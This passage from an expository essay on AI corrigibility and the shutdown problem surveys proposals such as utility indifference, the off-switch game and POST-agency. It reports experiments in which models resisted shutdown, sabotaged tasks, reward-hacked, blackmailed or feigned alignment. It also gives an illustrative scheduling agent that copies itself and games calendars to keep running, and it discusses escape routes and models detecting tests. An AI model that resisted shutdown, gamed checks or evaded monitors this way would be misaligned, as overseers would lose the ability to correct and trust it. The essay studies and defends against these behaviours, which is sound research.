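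Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor suggested looking for an action that is still the best one given the chance of a press that the action itself produces. In the simpler version of this rule, the asteroid leaves the agent with no such action. If the agent assumes that a press is unlikely, it should press only when the asteroid hits, but the asteroid will almost certainly hit, so a press becomes almost certain. If the agent instead assumes that a press is almost certain, it should press only when the asteroid misses, which makes a press unlikely. Their full version has the agent ignore whatever causes a press. Arbital suggests that such an agent might misbehave because it could give the actual world a probability close to zero.

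Armstrong and Laurent Orseau had more success with a narrower problem, showing that some simple learning systems don't learn to avoid interruptions. A Q-learner, for example, rates each situation by the best situation it could reach next, so an interruption doesn't lower the rating. Arbital's objection is that this works only because a Q-learner can't conceive of being interrupted, and a general intelligence probably could.

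All of these repairs except the work on interruptions are patches in the sense that they leave U_N as the programmers wrote it, although they change the combined function. Soares and colleagues suspect that no simple combination of U_N and U_S will work. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximiser until somebody presses the button can't also give up any U_N to stay correctable. This is stronger evidence against the approach than any number of separate findings, because the two requirements conflict as stated. Soares and colleagues also say that a project or method's failure to produce corrigible agents seems reason enough to give up on it.

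A commenter on Arbital's entry thought that balancing two utilities treated only symptoms. In the commenter's view, people had wanted to study corrigibility because it ought to follow from some kind of intellectual humility, which balancing utilities does not provide.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tries to keep the original goal, using a method that turns nearly any goal into a corrigible version. The method elicits predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent changes to its goal at no cost, and has the agent pursue that predicted reward myopically, without planning for later rewards. Because the prediction already assumes free prevention, the agent should gain nothing by actually trying to prevent changes. Hudson argues that the resulting goals perform as well as any corrigible goal can and discourage deliberate self-modification. So far he has tested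 them in gridworlds (small grid-based games) and by describing them to language models in a prompt. Neither test shows that training could give a capable model such a goal.

### Making the agent unsure of its goal

Other researchers have changed the objective itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot the aim of doing what is best for one human without telling it what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human what it plans to do and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

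Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and she knows what she wants, she will stop only the bad plan, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains by leaving the switch alone because it learns from her decision whether the plan is good, so nobody has to calculate an offset.

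But people make mistakes. If the person overseeing the robot makes the wrong choice with probability *q*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*q*, which is less than 2 when *q* is above 40 per cent. When the plan could do as much good as harm, a robot that favours acting should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95 per cent sure of its plan, for example, should wait only if the person errs less than 5 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes overrule people, and give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that five statistics determine what the robot does.

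Ryan Carey objected in 2018 that the robot's uncertainty has to be correct too. If the programmers wrongly specify the set of objectives the robot considers possible, an order to stop may no longer give it a reason to stop. Soares and colleagues had already described such a case, in which an agent maximises people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but they would still expect it to resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. Carey wanted designs that would obey a shutdown command even if the programmers had got most of the system wrong, as long as one small, verified part worked.

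Private information can also give an assistant a reason to avoid shutdown, as *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds when the human and the assistant each know things the other doesn't. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a robot can be both useful and easy to shut down only if how it evaluates shutdown depends on what the human has said. To make evasion impermissible, the robot must also give obedience infinitely more weight than the task. The paper does this with lexicographic utilities, which rank options by obedience first and use the task only to break ties.

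An infinite priority may create a new problem by making even the smallest gain in the chance of obeying matter more than the whole task. This gives the agent a reason to keep checking that it can still shut down. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might use valuable resources on such checks.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks the basic idea of the off-switch game holds up better than its critics allow. An urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, so an agent that cares about people should take it seriously. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something off the street than leave it, but drops it when told to. He says that a 2024 theorem by Elliott Thornley covers only the preferences an agent has before people ask it to stop. The theorem shows that, under certain conditions,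 an agent that expects to do better by carrying on will try to prevent shutdown. To show that an agent would still resist after being asked to stop, when the result could be catastrophic, Thornley would need the further premise that the agent will be badly confused about what people want or largely unconcerned with it, even after an emphatic warning.

Thorstad is right that this premise needs a defence. But Carey was worried about the kind of mistake that would make it true, and developers review an objective partly because they don't know whether they have made such a mistake.

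### Making run length irrelevant

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens in a run until shutdown. Such an agent prefers a good long run to a bad long run, but has no preference between a long run and a short one. Thornley proves that, given some other conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

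In the button example, suppose disabling the button lowers the value of a run by 1, whatever its length. The agent compares disabling the button with leaving it alone for each run length: 9 against 10 for a long run, and 1 against 2 for a short one. Disabling is worse in both cases, so the agent leaves the button alone. It gives no weight to the fact that disabling the button would guarantee the more valuable long run.

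Researchers have started to train this behaviour by reducing an agent's reward when it keeps choosing the same run length in repeated attempts at the same task. The agent learns to vary the length and to do as well as it can at each one. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al., 2025) found that simple agents could learn this in gridworlds. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen et al., 2026) extended the work to larger agents, and its April version reported near-perfect scores for a language model.

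On 7 October 2026 Cullen and colleagues announced that the order of the options had partly driven some of those language-model results. They reran the experiments on four models with the options in random order. When the models chose directly between a short run and a long one, they now scored 0.65 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 means an even mix of the two. Models with ordinary fine-tuning scored below 0.06.

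Cullen and colleagues also ran a harder test of whether the models would accept lower scores to influence when they were shut down, a choice they hadn't met in this training. In one prompt, a model writing a legal brief has a 65 per cent chance of a short run, in which the brief would score 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a long run, in which it would score 9. It can spend time on a script that raises the chance of the long run to 75 per cent, but this lowers the two scores to 1 and 7. The expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5. An agent of the kind Thornley wants would decline because the script lowers the score by 2 points at either length. Other prompts offered only a small gain in expected score. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each model accepted lower scores to influence its shutdown.

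| Model | Main test, ordinary fine-tuning | Main test, new reward | Small-gain test, ordinary fine-tuning | Small-gain test, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

The new reward lowered the rate in every model. Randomness alone doesn't explain the drop, because a model that merely became more random wouldn't fall below 50 per cent. But the rate should be zero, and on the main test every model still paid in at least about two-thirds of its answers. The models learned to vary the length of their runs much better than they learned not to interfere with shutdown, which is the behaviour that matters for safety.

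Thorstad objects that even successful training would make the agent less useful. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which would let it collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a fully trained agent of Thornley's kind presses it half the time, however many coins it could gain. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness ignores this loss, because it compares the agent's performance only with the best possible in a run of the length the agent chose. The loss should matter less when people decide how long the agent runs, since they can leave it on.

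Successors remain a weak point. One of the researchers, answering a question about the paper, said that Thornley's condition alone doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create other agents. The agent would create them if doing so looked good enough for every possible run length. He expected the risk to be manageable, because exact copies would have the same lack of preference and the agent wouldn't give up anything to hide them. This is a milder form of the flaw that Soares and colleagues found in the offset, and it remains after a complete change of objective.

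### Making correction the only goal

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) would remove U_N altogether. Building on work Max Harms of MIRI published in 2024, they propose an AI whose only goal is to empower a designated person, the principal, to guide, correct and control it. If the principal asks for cat pictures, the AI draws them because commands are one way the principal corrects it.

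Such an agent would give up the 0.1 to mend its button, because a working button gives the principal more control. It would have no reason to prefer machines that ignore the button, and it would preserve itself only as a tool for the principal, until the principal told it to stop. Potham and Harms also think corrigibility might reinforce itself, because a roughly corrigible AI could find that becoming more corrigible would serve its principal better.

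The main flaw is that the agent is only as good as its principal. In one of the paper's examples, the principal asks for a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the AI refuses and offers accurate history instead. The paper calls this a failure of corrigibility because the AI is pursuing something other than the principal's control. It proposes dealing with bad principals through governance around the system, including "technical limits preventing certain harmful actions regardless of principal commands". But these limits leave the agent's objective unchanged. If getting round a limit would give the principal more control, the agent has a reason to look for a way round it, and the cycle of review findings and patches could begin again.

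Potham and Harms report no experiments. Their research plan includes designing a formal measure of corrigibility, training models on examples, and testing whether the behaviour lasts in models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Without results, developers can't tell whether training would make corrigibility a model's goal or produce some imitation of it.

### Teaching the system what the patches have in common

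Armstrong has also suggested a way to make patching work better. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its programmers forbid breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, so they forbid that too, and so on. Armstrong proposed having the robot treat the patches as examples and infer the general rule that it shouldn't break vases. He hoped that an AI with enough varied patches could infer quite different restrictions, such as a rule against imprisoning small children. He didn't know whether this was possible, or whether the AI would just learn to manipulate the people writing the patches.

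One commenter on his proposal pointed out that it depends on which rule is simpler. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about white vases, so a learner that favours simple rules will find it. But if people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits its experience may be that button presses are good, which is the wrong lesson.

Thorstad gives some reason for optimism about trained models. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one, because training teaches it about theft and snakes in general. He also reports a 2026 experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that comes close to a test of successive patches. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5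 and xAI's Grok 4 still managed to answer further problems 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A clearer instruction lowered Grok 4's rate to 67 per cent, and one that gave shutdown priority over everything else lowered it to 2 per cent. In a separate test of three leading models, Google DeepMind researchers eliminated the resistance by also explaining how to shut down.

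These instructions left the models' training unchanged, and the resistance shrank with each one. The researchers counted any way of answering more problems as resistance, so the models weren't just switching to another way of continuing. This is a much better outcome than Arbital's story would suggest. But the task stayed the same throughout and the models didn't become more capable between instructions, so the experiment didn't test Arbital's prediction that a substitute will appear when an AI's options widen.

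Paul Christiano, commenting on Arbital's entry, agreed that developers can't make an AI safe by having it maximise something and ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties. He thought the approach looked "totally doomed", so he didn't expect anyone to build such a system. He said that if developers can't define what they want explicitly, they need a system that doesn't maximise an explicitly defined objective. He saw the problem of unblocked strategies as an argument against building AI that maximises such an objective, rather than a difficulty for every kind of AI.

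Christiano favoured agents that choose actions by whether people would approve of them. A respondent from Arbital's side thought the disagreement might be about whether advanced AI systems will maximise anything over a rich space of options, and bet that Christiano's agents would end up maximising too once someone worked out the design in more detail. A trained model has no explicit objective for its developers to patch, but if it searches widely for whatever scores best by some learned standard, it can still find a substitute for the behaviour they blocked.

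## Telling a flawed objective from an ordinary run of bugs

After several rounds of review, the company with the scheduling agent might have 20 findings and little idea what is causing them. Some may come from the agent's objective, while others may be bugs of the kind any large system has. The company can usually learn more from how the findings relate to one another and how the agent's behavior changes after repairs than from the number of findings.

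### Signs in the findings and the repairs

The clearest sign of a wrong objective is a newly found behavior that serves the same end as the ones the developers have already patched. If the company blocked both the copying and the calendar trick, the agent might start marking noon as a time when nobody may touch the servers. All three tricks keep it running through the afternoon. Unrelated coding errors would be unlikely to share an effect like this, but an agent's tricks can share one because each patch leaves the incentive behind them in place.

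But people can easily interpret almost anything a reward-trained agent does as a way of raising its score. The company can test that explanation by checking whether the agent behaves the same way when it has nothing to gain. On a day with no afternoon requests, stopping at noon doesn't lower the agent's score. If the agent fills the calendar only on busy days, it is probably doing so for the bookings. If it fills the calendar equally often on days without requests, the developers should look for another cause, such as a bad example in the training data.

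Reviewers can also test a patch on versions of an attack that the developers haven't seen. Suppose they write 30 versions, show the developers 20 and keep 10 secret. A patch that removed the cause should stop the secret versions about as often as the others. If it stops all 20 known versions but only 3 of the secret ones, the cause is still there. That cause may be an ordinary bug rather than the objective. For example, a programmer who corrects a time-zone error only for the Paris office will still get Tokyo wrong. A patch can also pass this test without removing the cause if the secret versions are just the known ones reworded.

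Some repairs cause new failures. Utility indifference stopped an agent from trying to control whether its shutdown button was pressed, but it also left the agent with no reason to fix a broken button. When a repair works against the objective, the agent gains by getting around it, and the new failure may show how. Ordinary software fixes also break things, so developers need to ask whether the new failure gives the agent back what the patch took away. A booking page that crashes after an update doesn't do this, which suggests an ordinary bug.

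If findings multiply as the model becomes more capable, that is another sign of a flawed objective, provided the reviewers put in the same effort. A better model should make fewer mistakes, but if its objective is wrong, it will also be better at finding harmful ways to score well. This comparison is hard to make fairly because the new model often comes with more tools and longer tasks, which give it more chances to fail, and the reviewers may have better tools too.

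The last and weakest sign is that severity doesn't fall over successive rounds of review. Developers might expect it to, since they try to repair the worst problems first. If reviewers find something as bad in the tenth round as in the first, the repairs may not have reached the source of the harm. The sign is weak because severity doesn't reliably fall in ordinary software either. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, fitted a decay curve to reported software vulnerabilities and found that the severe ones ran out slightly more slowly than the rest. His figures imply that half the severe flaws would surface in about 37 months, compared with 34 for all flaws.

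### Asking what happens without restraints

Developers can learn from a single finding by asking whether the system would do harm without its restraints. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* asks this about an AI that suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome, and counts any destructive action it would then take as a bug.

The test separates two of the findings about the scheduling agent. An all-powerful agent that still earned a point per booking would make sure nobody could stop it, so more knowledge and power would make the wrong objective more dangerous. But the same agent would no longer put meetings in the wrong time zone, because it would know the right one and gain nothing from the error.

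An AI can pass Arbital's test without being able to use unlimited power well. It could notice that something strange had happened and suspend itself. The entry compares two designs. In one, programmers watch for sudden gains in ability and are ready to press a pause button. In the other, the AI detects such a gain itself and pauses until the programmers have vetted it. The first design relies on a guess that the programmers will always react in time. Arbital still allows barriers such as a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, but only as a second line of defence. Developers should first design the AI to stay harmless even if every barrier fails.

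A commenter thought it was ambitious to require a system with many parts to stay safe even when only one part becomes omniscient. The commenter expected any huge gap in power to be noticed, and thought designers could say fairly precisely how small a gap had to be. The reply was that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead and either limit that part or shut down.

A more basic difficulty with a trained model is that nobody can make it omnipotent, so the test's answer is always a prediction. Developers can lift restraints one at a time in a simulation, but they will see only what the model does with the powers they thought to include. The test is most useful for sorting findings, because reviewers have to say whether they think the system failed through ignorance or because of what it was trying to do.

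### Three ways of counting

Engineers use reliability growth models to judge whether a product is running out of flaws. In the Goel–Okumoto model, which Rescorla uses, reviewers find flaws at a rate proportional to the number that remain. If a system starts with *a* flaws, reviewers should have found *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*)) of them by time *t*, where *b* sets the pace of discovery. The curve flattens as fewer flaws remain.

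The model assumes that repairs don't lead to new flaws. Suppose instead that a share *r* of repairs each lead to one new flaw, as happens when an agent moves to a substitute. The number of remaining flaws then shrinks at the rate *b*(1 − *r*) instead of *b*, and the total that reviewers eventually find rises from *a* to *a*/(1 − *r*). The table shows the expected findings per round for a system that starts with 40 flaws, when *b* is 0.5 per round.

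| Round | All repairs hold | Half of repairs open a new flaw | Nine in ten open a new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7 | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 13.8 | 18.6 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 10.7 | 17.7 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 16.0 |
| Eventual total | 40 | 80 | 400 |

By the fifth round, the developers should be able to tell whether their repairs are working. One round is too few, because chance alone could easily turn 16 findings into 20. If every repair opens a new flaw, the rate of discovery never falls. A steady rate doesn't prove that the objective is wrong, though, because a product that keeps gaining features will also keep gaining bugs.

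Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, can estimate the total number of flaws from a single round of review by two teams. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 4 are the same. The first team found 4 of the second team's 10, so it has probably found about 40 per cent of all the flaws. That suggests 12 / 0.4 = 30 in total. The teams have found 18 different flaws between them, which leaves 12 unseen.

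The estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If the 4 shared flaws were obvious and the rest were hard to find, the teams found 8 and 6 hard-to-find flaws with none in common. The real total could then be far higher than 30, and the method can't estimate it. Rescorla applies the same reasoning in reverse, using the share of all flaws that people ever find to estimate the chance that someone will rediscover a flaw.

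Good–Turing estimation gives the probability that the next finding will belong to a new class. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good published it in 1953, based on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. The estimate is the share of findings that are the only member of their class. If 8 of 20 findings are the only members of their classes, the chance that the next one will belong to a new class is about 40 per cent.

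To see why, suppose we set aside one of the 20 findings at random. It has a 40 per cent chance of belonging to a class that the other 19 don't include, because 8 of the 20 are the only findings in their class. More generally, a class that turns up with probability *p* is still unseen after *n* findings with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that the next finding belongs to a new class is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ over all classes. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, shows that this sum exactly equals the expected number of classes with a single member after *n* + 1 findings, divided by *n* + 1.

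The answer depends heavily on how people define the classes. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped items by how many words they shared. With narrow classes, nearly every item had a class to itself, and the estimated chance of finding something new stayed close to 100 per cent.

This dependence is useful if the company sorts its findings twice. Suppose it first sorts the 20 by what the agent did. Eight methods appear once and six appear twice, so the next finding has about a 40 per cent chance of using a new method. It then sorts them by what the agent gained. Seventeen kept the agent running past noon, and the other three were time-zone errors that gained it nothing. Both groups have more than one member, so the estimated chance that the next finding belongs to a new group is zero, although 20 findings are too few to rule one out.

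When most findings fall into one class, they probably share a cause, and if new methods keep appearing, the patching may never end. Seeing both suggests that one incentive is driving the agent to try many routes, as the nearest unblocked strategy problem predicts. If what the agent gained varied as much as how it gained it, the company would more likely have many separate bugs, which a new objective wouldn't fix.

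### Whether software runs out of flaws

The longest records of an ordinary run of bugs come from software. Rescorla studied these records because he doubted that finding security holes was worth the effort. Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, and many users take months to install the patch. Publication helps only if attackers would otherwise have found the same flaw, which is unlikely if the supply of flaws is almost endless.

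He used ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. For four systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, he fitted trends to the number of flaws people found in each quarter after release, and none showed a significant decline. He then grouped 1,391 flaws by the year each first appeared in a program. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in the rate at which people found flaws. The half-life of 34 months came from pooling all the data in a way that he expected to exaggerate the decline, and he couldn't rule out that there was no decline. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, discussed his analysis and concluded that the supply of security bugs seemed "practically inexhaustible".

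Ozment and Schechter thought the index was too crude to settle this, partly because it didn't reliably record when a flaw had first appeared. They used OpenBSD's full history of code changes to date the 140 flaws in their study, 87 of which were already in the first version. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Finding half of the 87 still took more than two and a half years.

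They also tried seven reliability growth models, one of which fitted acceptably. By its estimate, people were finding an old flaw every 20 days at the start and every 42 days at the end, and had found 67.6 per cent of them. That would leave roughly 40 in the code. According to a note in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, the larger data set showed that the rate of discovery began to decline later, and fell more slowly, than Ozment had first estimated.

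In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020, bringing it to 263 flaws, and added 1,630 flaws from nine years of the Firefox browser. Flaws per line of code fell over time in both, but newly written code showed no steady improvement. The latest releases may also look cleaner than they are because people have had less time to find their flaws.

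Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities, and the number of fixes may follow the number of people working on them. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) examined 292 Mozilla vulnerability reports and found that the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A drop in fixes could therefore mean that the software has improved or that people have moved on to other work.

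This evidence suggests that carefully maintained software does run out of flaws, but that this takes years. An AI developer who sees no clear decline in findings after three rounds of review in three months has therefore learned very little about the objective. The comparison works better for bugs in the software around a model than for the model's learned behaviour, which retraining can change all at once.

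The same studies show how a concentration of flaws can mislead. Ozment and Schechter found that one directory in OpenBSD's kernel had 17 flaws, more than any other of its kind, and that 15 of them dated from the first version. Many involved the code that processes signals, the short messages that interrupt a running program. This is a good reason to rewrite the signal code, but not to abandon the operating system.

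In the 22 years of data that Shi and colleagues studied, the directory still had the most flaws. But a small program for switching between user accounts had the most flaws per line of code. Large components collect more flaws partly because they contain more code. Reviewers of an AI system should likewise account for how much time they spent looking for each kind of failure, or they may see a shared cause in a pattern that only reflects where they chose to look.

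### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Failure counts are harder to trust for AI because red teams search for failures rather than sampling them at random. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding an input that elicits a failure doesn't establish how often the model fails. Attackers also adapt to each repair, so the flaws they find after a patch are not a representative sample of those that existed before it.

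Two teams may not search independently either. Suppose both teams in the capture-recapture example start from the same published attacks, or use the same language model to write their prompts, and share 8 findings instead of 4. The estimated total drops from 30 to 15, and since the teams have found 14 different flaws, only one appears to be left. A bonus for originality inflates the Good–Turing estimate, because a team will skip any attack that resembles an earlier one. If 18 of its 20 reports are each the only one in their class, the estimated chance that the next report reveals a new class is 90 per cent, regardless of how many flaws the model has.

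Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing a model on tasks like those its users will give it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to bound the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. A developer can check the bound after every session and stop testing when it is low enough, although doing so would invalidate an ordinary statistical test.

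It is based on a bet that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10 per cent. In a simple version, a gambler's money grows by a factor of 1.1 after each session without a new kind of failure and shrinks to a tenth after a session with one. If the chance is exactly 10 per cent, the expected factor is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the chance is higher, the gambler loses on average. If the chance stayed at 10 per cent or more, the gambler would therefore turn 1 into 20 at most 5 per cent of the time. In this version, 32 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure would be enough to reach 20.

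Coding agents produce many new failures early on, so Li and colleagues average over bets of different sizes that start at different times. They tried the method on 5,001 real coding sessions. A language model judged which sessions had failed, and they grouped the failures into 538 categories. The method took about 3,045 sessions on average just to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 per cent. The categories were narrow. At most 1,033 sessions had failed, an average of fewer than two per category, and broader categories would probably have lowered the number of sessions needed.

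The method lets developers count a failure as new whenever their existing fixes wouldn't have dealt with it. This roughly measures whether the list of patches is nearly complete. But the proof requires that the chance of a new failure never rises and that developers know how the test tasks differ from real use. A patch that pushes the agent to a substitute behaviour may raise that chance, and the bound would then no longer hold. Developers would have to restart the count after each patch that changes the agent's behaviour.

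*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem that a company may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to answer billions. The researchers estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad answer, then used the highest probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set of queries.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries works once in 10⁶ tries, and the worst of 1,000 works once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, and the method assumes it will fall by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 should work about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

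In tests involving requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, these forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure 72 per cent of the time. They were too low, the more dangerous error, 34 per cent of the time. Jones and colleagues also tested power-seeking, self-preservation and a model's attempts to copy itself elsewhere. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under 100,000 generated system prompts, which are standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job. When no prompt in the small test set had made the model favour the bad answer, the forecast of the highest probability of that answer in the larger set was off by 0.14 on average.

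The study didn't test attackers who adapt, and its multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open-ended work. The result still matters for interpreting a rising number of findings, because more queries will turn up rarer failures even if the model hasn't changed. Reviewers who compare an old model with a new one should therefore hold both the number of queries and their own effort fixed.

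None of these methods accounts for a model that learns the tests. Once developers train on a set of findings, good results on that set no longer show that they have fixed the cause, and even secret variants become less useful if reviewers keep reporting which ones failed. A model may also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. The number of findings would then fall, and new kinds of failure would stop appearing, even if the objective were as bad as before.

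## Changing what a system wants rather than what it is permitted to do

Once the company with the scheduling agent has traced most of its findings to the agent's objective, banning another behaviour will probably just lead the agent to substitute a different one. The company needs an agent that has no reason to stay on past noon. For a trained model, that means changing the training and then checking whether the goals changed along with the behaviour.

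### Direction, limitation and opposition

In Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, Yudkowsky distinguishes three ways to keep an advanced AI from doing harm. With direction, the AI wants to do the right thing in some domain. With limitation, it doesn't think or act in domains where its developers haven't aligned it. With opposition, the developers assume that the AI would do wrong if it could, and try to stop it from succeeding.

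Suppose an AI suddenly gets full access to the internet. A well-directed AI uses it to do good, because it wants to and understands which actions turn out well. A limited AI does nothing with it, because its programmers haven't approved the internet as something it may think about. Opposition means keeping the AI's computer offline and its processors in a Faraday cage, in case the AI works out how to send phone signals by manipulating its own memory.

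The company's bans on copying and on noon meetings were examples of opposition, because the agent still gained by staying on. Scoring the agent on the share of requests it completes was an attempt at direction. Limitation would mean building an agent that makes no plans about servers. That would prevent the copying, but the agent can't do its job without thinking about calendars, so it might still find the calendar trick. Arbital has a separate category, stabilising, for faults such as memory leaks that a sufficiently advanced AI would fix in itself. The time-zone error roughly belongs there.

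Yudkowsky prefers direction and limitation because of the non-adversarial principle, the rule that an AI should be designed so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. Developers who seal an AI in a box and expect it to look for a way out are counting on its search to find nothing. According to Arbital, such a design has already failed when the search begins, even if the AI finds no way out. The developers chose to run that computation, and they can't be confident that they have thought of every route it might try.

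Barriers remain only a fallback. Arbital compares them to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which is there in case the core melts, although nobody expects it to. If the AI does try to escape, its developers should be astonished and look for the assumption that failed. A company that records a blocked escape attempt only as a success for the barrier therefore misses the more important finding, which is about the objective.

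In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, Yudkowsky applies the principle to each safety measure, saying developers should ask how to keep it from setting the AI against them. He suggests aiming first for an AI that doesn't interfere with the measure, because an AI that is enthusiastic about it can also be dangerous. For example, an AI that badly wanted to stay in its box might build a superintelligence outside to make sure it did. But an AI that rewrites its own code needs some positive reason to keep a safety routine, or it will tend to drop the routine from the next version. Utility indifference had a similar flaw when the shutdown button broke.

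Arbital describes how to implement the principle as "a major open problem". A capable enough search for ways to fetch coffee will also turn up ways to avoid being switched off, for the same reason as in Omohundro's chess example. Nobody knows a general way to get the coffee without the resistance to shutdown. Limitation is hard for a related reason. An AI that models the world accurately will tend to model its own off switch, because the switch is part of the world.

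Developers don't write a trained model's search, and they can't tell from the model's behaviour whether it never looked for a way around its restrictions or looked and found none. But they can change its training by correcting the rewards and tasks, changing how the training describes the conduct it rewards, or teaching the model principles and the reasons for them.

### Flawed rewards and what models learn from them

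Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing what its designers wanted, as when a coding model passes its tests without solving the problem. A study that Anthropic published in November 2025 suggests that the damage can spread far beyond the hacked test, so fixing each test may not be enough.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used the company's production reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks where the models could cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

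*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a similar effect with less alarming faults, where training a model in one fault increased another. Training a model only to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming tests from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent.

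Anthropic tried to repair a misaligned model with ordinary safety training, which rewards a model based on people's judgements of its answers. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model was still misaligned in some contexts afterwards. A developer who tested only the contexts where it behaved well would have thought the repair had worked.

MacDiarmid and colleagues got better results by changing how the training described the hacks. They added a system prompt telling the model that hacking was acceptable in these tasks, a method known as inoculation prompting. The model still hacked, but it didn't become misaligned more broadly. According to Jose and Stastny, this was the most reliable of the remedies the team tried.

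*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the method as teaching the model a different link between prompts and behaviour. Only the training prompts give permission to hack, so the model learns to hack when it has permission, and the flawed part of the reward has less effect on what it does after release. Without that permission in training, the model may learn something more general, such as that it is a system that cheats.

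Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. They then averaged ten measures of misalignment. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its employer from installing a system that would detect misalignment. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking trading rules, which would lead the firm to expand its use of the AI.

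The five runs with neither an inoculation prompt nor corrected tasks scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on average. Runs with the inoculation prompt scored about the same as runs that never learned to hack. Correcting the tasks so that none of the tricks worked also kept misalignment low. But in an earlier replication, Satvik Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested, so developers can't assume it will work for theirs.

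Inoculation prompting is a redesign in that it changes the training process, but the reward is still wrong and the model still learns to cheat. When a developer knows about a loophole, closing it is better because the model then never practises the cheat. The prompt is more useful as a precaution against loopholes that nobody has found.

### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two small models that trained with an extra sentence in their prompts and exploited a loophole nearly 100 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the sentence, the hacking almost disappeared. They concluded that the behaviour depended on the prompt and that the models hadn't deeply internalised it. But such behaviour can return when a user writes something similar to the removed sentence.

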